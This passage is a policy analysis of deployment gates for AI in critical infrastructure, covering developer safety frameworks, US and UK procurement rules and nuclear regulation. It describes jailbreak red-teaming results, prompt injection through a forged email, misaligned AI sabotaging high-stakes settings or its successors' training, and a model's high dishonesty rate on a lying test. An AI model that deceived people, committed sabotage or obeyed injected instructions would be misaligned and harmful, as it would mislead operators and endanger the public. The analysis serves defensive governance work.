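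In its May 2025 report, Anthropic interpreted this standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, such as a duty to guard against every path or block every attack, but rejected them as disproportionate.

Anthropic worried most about an amateur who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak. Its main defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material in real time.

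The best evidence came from a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In a previous trial, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that, on most questions, produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

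These figures help estimate how long an attack would take, and for that purpose the minimum of 33 hours matters more than the average of 50. A real attacker could need longer, because the organisers graded the answers and gave participants feedback that an attacker would not get. On one question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Anyone who copies a published jailbreak could need much less time. A person who plans to spend months on a weapon could presumably spare 33 hours.

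Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it released might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and it wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. To check, it replayed attacks that outside testers had used against an early version. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This result is encouraging, but replaying old attacks does not measure worst-case robustness.

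The company's case depends as much on fixing its defenses quickly as on resisting attacks. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its test data, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. On one dataset, the share of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The attackers in the second half could not adapt to the new classifier, so the experiment probably overstates how long such a fix would hold.

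Anthropic set no numerical target, but it expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That may be tolerable if an attacker needs months of steady help, because each fix interrupts the work. It would be far too weak a standard for the hypothetical control room, where an attacker may need only one wrong switching order and can wait for a day when a jailbreak works.

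Anthropic removed the phrase about persistent attempts when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", as well as access controls, red-teaming and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks.

A baseline is easier to check than a phrase like "persistent attempts", because Anthropic can run the old and new classifiers side by side. But the promise is ambiguous about which attacks count. Suppose the original classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks known in 2025 but would block only 70% of those known in 2027. A new classifier that blocks 70% of the 2027 attacks would match the original in a side-by-side test, but users and the public would have much less protection than they had in 2025. To keep protection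 constant, Anthropic would have to block 95% of the attacks known at any given time.

Version 3.4 also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold above, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This should include an argument that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

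Its reason for the separation is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to careless ones. Anthropic does commit to delaying its most capable models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety.

The worry about competitors applies to infrastructure too. If one developer refused to let its model into a control room, the utility could buy from another or download an open-weight model. But this is also a reason to doubt that voluntary gates are enough, since competition limits how strict each company can make its gate. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

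### A rule for high-stakes settings

Most of the thresholds in version 3.4 concern what a model can do. One row of the policy, headed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", also depends on how people use the model, which makes it the most relevant to where a model is connected. (A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

The row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successors' training. It may later apply in government and other high-stakes settings.

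Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that these systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first this can be a simple argument based on what the model cannot do. As models improve, it will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. The company will publish reports every three to six months describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

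The control-room assistant would probably fall outside this row. Its operators rely on it and it can influence important equipment, but a regional blackout is much less severe than a global catastrophe. The recommended evidence also concerns a tendency towards sabotage, and an assistant without that tendency can still propose opening the wrong breaker because a forged email misled it. The row may cover prompt injection, since it includes systems that someone directs towards sabotage, even inadvertently, but none of the listed evidence measures resistance to prompt injection.

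The row is still a useful model for an infrastructure rule, because it shows that a developer can base a trigger on access and reliance. A trigger for a power grid would need to cover much smaller disasters, and the evidence would need to include tests by outside attackers.

### xAI's one in twenty

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did publish a number. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August of that year, the criterion for deploying a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The queries came from an internal benchmark on biology and chemistry that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

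xAI's 5% threshold is easy to check, but xAI did not specify whether the test would include jailbreaks. A model that refuses 95% of plain requests may refuse far fewer disguised ones. Even if the test included jailbreaks, the result would be an average, so a model would pass with an answer rate of 4% if one jailbreak in 25 always worked and the rest never did.

A 5% answer rate could also mean different things in practice. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who asked the same forbidden question 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). If the model instead always answered the same few questions and never the others, asking again would not help, and the danger would depend on which questions it answered. xAI did not explain why 1 in 20 was acceptable in either case.

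The number also did not cover attacks on infrastructure. xAI listed major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the harms it wanted to prevent, and prompt injection among the attacks it was working to resist, but it set no threshold for either. For cyberattacks, it relied on training and instructing its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, reasoning that the models were still less capable than a human professional. It also allowed exceptions for trusted users and for releases whose expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had revealed.

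Such a criterion can do little to bind the company that wrote it. The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The following week, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The criterion contained no exception for coding models, although the framework's general clause about benefits might have allowed one.

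Both numbers were still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company issued on 30 December to comply with a new Californian law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits both and sets no numerical thresholds in their place. xAI now promises to judge from the evidence as a whole whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin of unspecified size.

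The Californian law may have made developers less willing to set numerical thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company has broken a promise of "less than 1 out of 20" than a promise to keep risks acceptable. However, xAI kept its numbers in the version of its framework that it wrote for this law, so the fines cannot be the whole explanation.

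### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. According to Stelling and colleagues, the safeguards against misuse in the April 2025 version aim to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and restrict some abilities to users OpenAI has vetted. The company lists possible safeguards and ways to test them but does not commit to particular ones. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision.

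The framework had its most serious test so far when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level meant OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before release, which is how a scaling policy is supposed to work.

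OpenAI had already begun to tighten its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

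OpenAI also wants developers to document safety before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and external release. A public chatbot and a control-room assistant would both count as external release.

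Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" for similar dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, is in some ways vaguer than the previous version. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, but now says only that it "may" update them if monitoring after release shows a need. The company also removed some numerical benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and now allows itself to justify a release partly by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models.

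| Framework | Main trigger | Numerical threshold for robustness | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability, plus one row on use in high-stakes settings | None; classifiers at least as robust as the first ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | None | Company leaders; a board committee can reverse them |
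| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Level | None | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk assessment before release, at least yearly, and after certain changes | None; fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries until the June revision | The company, with no body named |

### Scores against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. The median was 18%.

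The most relevant criterion for a deployment gate is whether a framework offers proof that the safeguards on a released model are sufficient. The highest score on this was 25%, which six companies reached, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly because they described some process for testing their safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for those safeguards. Outside verification was also rare, with OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scoring highest at 25%.

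Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The xAI framework they assessed seems to contradict this, since it included a threshold of 1 in 20. But that threshold applied to answers to a fixed set of queries, and the framework didn't specify an attack, so it was at best a weak exception.

The scores call for some caution because they measure what companies put in their frameworks, and the companies' actual practices may be better or worse. Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which gives hours of red-teaming and repair times, did not count because it is a separate document. The assessment also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, not the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

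Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most therefore have a procedure for this decision, but they offer little proof that their safeguards work. Even a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 25% on proof that its safeguards for released models are sufficient, although its overall score would be 54%, three times the median.

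### Can developers judge themselves?

The obvious criticism of these policies is that the developer writes the standard, interprets it, runs the test and grades the result, and loses money if the model fails. In its May 2025 report, for example, Anthropic chose one of several possible readings of "robust to persistent attempts" under which its safeguards passed. That reading may well have been correct, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it along with the weaknesses in its evidence, but nobody outside the company had the authority to insist on a stricter one.

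Version 3.4 adds limited outside checks. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. About once a year, outside reviewers also check whether the company followed its procedures, but they do not assess whether its models were safe.

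Self-assessment also depends on teams that the company can reorganise at any time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A utility that relied on the team's work would have little way of finding out which account was right.

The best argument for letting developers set their own gates is that they have knowledge and access that outsiders lack. They can test a model before release, watch for attacks across all their customers, and retrain a classifier within hours, none of which a facility or regulator could easily do. These advantages are good reasons to have developers produce the evidence and make the repairs, but they don't justify letting the developer alone decide whether the evidence is good enough.

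### The missing question of where the model is installed

Most of these triggers don't depend on where the model is installed, which is a more basic problem for infrastructure. If a utility uses one model both to write outage texts and to propose switching orders, a capability threshold applies equally to both uses. Neither a capability threshold nor the computing threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers a small model that operates a transmission breaker.

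This makes sense because the policies are mainly concerned with users who want help with a weapon, and the location of those users matters little. Developers also often don't know where their models are used, especially when a supplier builds the model into its own product, and with open-weight models they may never find out.

A few provisions do cover how a model is deployed. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its safeguards before offering an existing model through a new kind of product. xAI may re-evaluate a model if its use, or its integration into xAI's own systems, materially increases the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. None of these provisions clearly requires a new test when a customer connects a model to its own control network.

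The safeguards are also poorly suited to the control room. Anthropic's classifiers screen for material about weapons, and an email falsely reporting a damaged transformer contains none. The assistant could therefore have full ASL-3 protections and still be easy to mislead. The grid operator would learn more from an estimate of how much effort a successful prompt injection would take.

The match is better in an automated laboratory, where the user may be the danger. But Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers if their legitimate work requires it. A biology laboratory is an obvious candidate, and someone could use its equipment to make a dangerous substance from a model's answer. Anthropic checks these customers' legitimacy and security and monitors their use, which should help. Even so, the exemption could remove a safeguard in the kind of place where a successful attack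 would do the most harm.

Developers could close part of this gap by writing contracts that require customers to tell them before connecting a model to operational technology or laboratory equipment. That connection would then trigger new tests. This would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer could cut off a customer who broke the rule. It would do little about models that customers have already downloaded.

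## The case for gates in government purchasing

Customers can write conditions into contracts too. A government can refuse to buy a model, or to keep running one, until someone has shown that the model withstands attack. This requires no new general law, and the government can set the condition for a federal dam without deciding what every private company must do.

Supporters of purchasing gates also expect the benefits to spread to buyers outside government. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, to set safety standards for federal cars. Carmakers then made much of the required equipment standard for all buyers, and the first federal safety standards for all new cars, in 1967, drew heavily on GSA's.

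Something similar could happen with language models. A developer that trains its model to ignore instructions hidden in emails will probably sell the same model to everyone, because maintaining two is expensive. But it can more easily reserve filters, monitoring and access rules for one customer. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered separate government versions of their products. A private grid operator might therefore get the more robust model without the added filters, monitoring and access rules.

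### What agencies must do before using AI

The main American rules are two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. One, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers using AI and is known as M-25-21. The other, M-25-22, covers buying it. OMB still listed both in July 2026, and had added M-26-04, on political neutrality in AI, and M-26-05, on software and hardware security.

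M-25-21 puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on critical infrastructure, public safety, health or several other interests. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services and traffic control
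- movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
- the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- the design, construction or testing of equipment or public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum that named electrical grids, dams, water systems and nuclear reactors individually. The new wording is shorter but probably still covers them. However, election infrastructure is no longer on the list, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

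These rules cover a substantial part of the American grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation, supplies power to about ten million people and runs seven nuclear reactors. The Bonneville Power Administration operates about three-quarters of the high-voltage network in its part of the Pacific Northwest. If either connected an assistant that proposes switching orders, OMB's presumption of high impact would probably apply. Having a human operator would not by itself exempt the assistant, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

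Before deployment, an agency must test a high-impact system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and prepare plans to reduce the risks. If the agency cannot access the model or the code, it can query the service and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results.

This test measures average-case performance, so it could easily miss a weakness that only an attacker would look for. Vought lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the things that can make AI risky, but the testing requirement does not mention it. He also encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their models on the test data, which would make a pilot's results more reliable but would not test the model against an attacker.

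The agency must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system's performance and security, train its operators and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. M-25-21 therefore requires a documented process but does not set a minimum level of robustness. Its approach is still better than the EU's arrangement for infrastructure in one respect, because the official who signs works for the system's user, not its seller.

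Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices for both new and existing systems. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The American rule is stricter than the EU's for existing systems, since the EU will exempt unchanged systems already on the market. But discontinuing an assistant may be hard in a control room, since operators who have relied on it for a year may be out of practice at working without it.

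### Waivers, pilots and exemptions

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Nearly everything a grid operator does is critical, so an officer could interpret the second ground very broadly.

The waiver procedure imposes some discipline. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that each waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification, so an officer who waived testing for a dam would have to justify that publicly. However, M-25-21 also makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

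It is easier to avoid needing a waiver than to get one. An agency official can determine that a use on OMB's list is not actually high-impact. The official only has to document the reasons and notify the chief AI officer, who can overrule the determination but does not have to approve it. The official would usually argue that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. An official could argue this about the control-room assistant because an operator accepts or rejects every proposal, but that seems fair only if the operator has the time and information to check each one.

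The government's personnel office has already used this kind of reasoning. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). However, OMB's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

M-25-21 exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, but it does not define either limit. It says participants should be able to opt out "when possible", but people who live below a dam cannot opt out of a pilot at the dam. The exemption covers pilots in which the model's output has real effects, not just pilots in shadow mode, which would be fairly harmless.

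M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so it leaves out some important users. The White House issued a separate directive for those systems in June 2026, which pushes agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

Most scientific facilities also fall outside M-25-21. The memorandum's definition of an agency excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, which include nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. It also does not cover the use of AI to carry out basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop an AI application for an agency. OMB's high-impact list includes robots that handle dangerous chemicals, but such a robot may well need no test if it is used in a national laboratory.

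### What suppliers must promise

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers purchases begun since about October 2025. Agencies must tell bidders when they plan a high-impact use, and must write contracts that let them monitor the system and comply with M-25-21. Where practicable, they should also test products before choosing one. These are again process requirements, and M-25-22 sets no pass mark for robustness.

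GSA's standard contract clause for AI is more specific about suppliers. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, the June draft covered only large language models that process government data, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

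This narrowing matters for infrastructure because the final clause no longer covers some systems that the March draft did, such as a conventional predictive model that controls grid frequency and could be fooled by false sensor readings.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for safety, bias, truthfulness and any other factors it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could use these powers to build a deployment gate by choosing an attack test and a threshold, but the clause does not require it to test anything.

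Suppliers must also give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. This would cover a supplier that loosened its filters to reduce complaints, although control room operators could use the weakened model for a week before being told. It would probably not cover a new jailbreak published online, because the supplier would have changed nothing.

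A supplier shows compliance by providing attestations from its subcontractors and records of its own checks on them. The clause therefore relies largely on suppliers' statements, though the government has the right to check further.

Such statements can be enforced under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. In May 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a firm that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements. But as with developers' own policies, a number is easier to enforce than a promise of "best efforts", which is a good reason to put a threshold in the contract.

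The public argument over the clause was largely about politics. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) implemented an executive order against "woke AI" by adding neutrality terms to purchases of language models. GSA later cut most of this language from its clause. Procurement law specialist Jessica Tillipman said the cuts reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The Pentagon nevertheless issued guidance on applying the neutrality rules to its own purchases in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

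Within about 15 months of the executive order, the government had added a new property of AI models to its standard contract terms, faster than the EU's standards bodies have managed. But suppliers and civil liberties groups both complained that nobody knew what the property meant. A robustness requirement would have the same problem unless it specified the attacks and the attacker's budget.

The government no longer requires suppliers of ordinary software to sign a standard form about how securely they developed their products. M-26-05 ended that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs.

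### Cloud authorisation

An agency that wants to put federal data into a commercial cloud service normally needs one with an authorisation from FedRAMP, a security programme that GSA runs. The supplier documents its security controls, such as those for access, encryption, logging and incident response. In the traditional procedure, an independent assessor then checks the controls and tries to break into the service. The EU's rules for infrastructure AI don't provide for such an outside assessor.

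But the examiner mostly tests the service around the model, checking whether an intruder can reach the servers or one customer can read another's data. A prompt injection can arrive in a legitimate email, without a break-in, so a service could have excellent FedRAMP results and still run a model that almost any stranger could mislead. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services for federal workers, on a faster route that relies more on automated evidence. The criteria for priority included single sign-on and the separation of customers' data, but not an attack success rate.

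NIST has been drafting extra security controls for AI systems, including agents, and these could fill part of the gap. They would not help where an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because FedRAMP covers only cloud services. This is a large exception for infrastructure, since many control rooms, with good reason, keep their operational technology off the cloud.

### Security rules for defence contractors

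In defence, Congress has come much closer to addressing adversarial robustness than anything in M-25-21 does. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days to write a policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must cover threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering and supply chain attacks.

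Under a separate provision, the department must develop a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, and then write that framework into its purchasing rules. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned data, tampering, theft and disloyal employees. Congress also directed the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027. None of these provisions sets a maximum attack success rate, so contractors must follow a documented process, but the department has to supply the details.

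Congress wanted the contractor framework to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence suppliers show that they protect sensitive information. Depending on the contract, a supplier assesses itself, hires an accredited assessor or is assessed by the government. That range would suit AI quite well, because the department could save the expensive assessments for the most dangerous uses. But the certification's rollout was discouragingly slow. The department published the first version in January 2020 and began to put it into contracts in November 2025.

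Most of the contractor framework also concerns protecting the model itself from theft and tampering. This protection is valuable, partly because an attacker with a stolen copy can search it for weaknesses at leisure, but it does not show whether a model managing a military base's power supply would accept a forged maintenance report as genuine.

### Britain's purchasing rules

The UK relies more on guidance. The government's February 2025 *AI Playbook* advises departments to involve their purchasing staff early and warns them about threats such as prompt injection and poisoned data. A separate policy note on AI in procurement suggests questions that departments can ask bidders about their use of AI, which bidders answer with their own statements.

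The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, covers testing in more detail. Under the code, developers test their models before release, and the organisations that operate the systems test them again before deployment. The code recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. It is voluntary and describes a documented process without setting a numerical threshold. ETSI, a standards body, has since turned it into a European standard that any buyer can cite in a contract.

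Unlike American federal rules, Britain's Procurement Act 2023 applies to some contracts of private utilities that hold special or exclusive rights, such as the companies that run electricity networks and water supplies. The act governs how these companies run competitions for those contracts and does not currently set requirements for how well an AI model must resist attack. But it gives the UK an existing legal route to regulating private utilities' purchases. Ministers could start with the organisation that balances Great Britain's grid, because it has been publicly owned since October 2024.

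None of the American or British rules requires a measured level of adversarial robustness:

| Rule | Main requirement | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact uses | Documented process |
| M-25-22 | Contracts that allow monitoring and compliance with M-25-21 | Documented process |
| M-26-04 | Neutrality terms for language models | Supplier's documents, not about attacks |
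| M-26-05 | Whatever assurance each agency chooses for its software | Supplier's statement, if the agency wants one |
| GSA clause | Checks on subcontractors and notice of weaker guardrails | Mostly suppliers' statements; the government may test |
| FedRAMP | Security controls for cloud services | Documented process with outside assessment |
| 2026 defence act | Security policy and contractor framework for AI | Documented process, with details left to the department |
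| UK policy note on AI in procurement | Questions to bidders | Supplier's statement |
| UK AI security code | Testing before release and deployment | Documented process, voluntary |

### Private utilities and unskilled buyers

The most serious limit on this approach is that governments do not buy most of the AI that will run infrastructure. OMB's memoranda do not bind the investor-owned companies that serve roughly seven in ten American electricity customers, or the cities and other local bodies that supply most of the drinking water.

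The federal government can also influence some purchases beyond its own. State and local governments can already buy information technology from GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA planned to add the AI clause to that catalogue in November 2026. A city water department could therefore choose a product that had passed a federal attack test, if such a test existed. The federal government can also attach conditions to grants. The 2021 infrastructure law lets the Energy Department require a cybersecurity plan from recipients of certain grants, and a similar condition could cover AI connected to a grid. Neither approach would affect a utility that didn't use the catalogue or take the grant.

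The government's purchasing power also depends on suppliers wanting its business. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to GSA's June draft, and that GSA then relaxed several terms. GSA exempted fully open models from some foreign-control requirements, but not open-weight models. Two House committee chairs want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. A strict robustness threshold would face similar pressure from suppliers, especially if only one or two could meet it.

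A government may also use its power as a buyer for purposes that have little to do with safety. The Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain in 2026 after a dispute over the limits the company placed on military uses of its models. A federal appeals court backed the department, interpreting a supply-chain security law broadly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A robustness gate depends on suppliers admitting weaknesses promptly, which they may be slower to do if they fear that an unhappy customer will exclude them altogether.

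Buyers may also be unable to interpret the evidence. Suppose one supplier reports that none of 200 attacks on its assistant succeeded, and another that 6 of 2,000 did. If the attempts were independent, the second result is stronger evidence of a low success rate. At 95% confidence, the first is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.5%, while the second makes a rate above about 0.6% unlikely. Even that comparison would mislead if skilled testers had written the 200 attacks for that particular assistant and the 2,000 were old attacks copied from the internet. A contracting officer who normally buys office software can't be expected to notice these problems.

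The government has people who can test how well AI models resist attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with. These results cover particular attacks, not the worst case, but a buyer could use them to reject a clearly weak product.

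A central team could run such tests once and share the results with every agency, which would fit OMB's existing instruction to reuse assessments of AI performance. But it could not test everything centrally, because some risks depend on conditions that differ between control rooms. For example, whether a forged email can lead to a wrong switching order depends on which emails the assistant reads, what its operators check and which interlocks are in place.

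## The case for leaving the decision to each facility's regulator

Supporters of this approach argue that the danger of an AI model depends on what the equipment it connects to can do, so the equipment's regulator should decide what the model may access. Nuclear plants and large grids already have oversight bodies whose inspectors or auditors know the equipment. A nuclear regulator knows what happens when a particular valve closes at the wrong moment. A general AI authority would have to learn this for every kind of plant, and a central testing team cannot easily learn how each control room differs.

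This approach also covers cases that the developers' policies miss, because a facility regulator looks at changes to the plant regardless of the model's size or capability.

### Regulation by function

Regulation by function means that the evidence a regulator asks for depends on the task. A regulator might ask for very little evidence before allowing a language model to summarise maintenance logs, more before allowing the same model to recommend postponing a repair, and a great deal before allowing it to move a valve.

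In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out a version of this idea in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They sort uses of AI by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how autonomous the system is. If a failure would have little effect, the operator may have more freedom. If a failure could have a large effect but people have time to check the output, their checks must be robust. If they don't have time, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage.

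Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, adds another factor, namely whether anyone would notice the failure. It rates the risk as follows:

| Effect of a failure on safety functions | Failure easy to detect | Failure hard to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
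| Significant | Medium | High |

Adelard left out how often failures happen, because this is hard to determine for AI. The omission matters less for attacks, whose frequency depends on the attacker. An attacker also affects which column applies. Many accidental errors are obvious, such as a proposal to open every breaker at once, but someone who forges an email will try to make the resulting proposal look routine. A regulator who takes attacks seriously should therefore probably put the control-room assistant in the right-hand column, even if operators easily spot most of its ordinary mistakes.

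Adelard also rates systems by autonomy. It classes those that inform or advise as low risk, those with limited control as medium and fully autonomous ones as high. But it warns that an advisory system could be very risky if it misled operators about critical operations.

Judging the severity of an AI function correctly takes knowledge of the plant. The Idaho laboratory ranked predictive maintenance as the least severe of the AI uses it considered, which is reasonable for most utilities. But the three nuclear regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which can shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. A supplier who has never worked in a nuclear plant might not think of this.

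### Nuclear plants: the existing gates

Nuclear regulators already had controls on changes to a plant, and these apply to AI by default. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes its framework as technology neutral, so the same principles apply to AI as to any other technology. The plant's operator proposes the evidence and has to show in a safety case that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. For the most significant changes, ONR can require its agreement before the work goes ahead. ONR is independent of both the supplier and the operator, whereas the EU's AI Act does not require an independent assessor for infrastructure.

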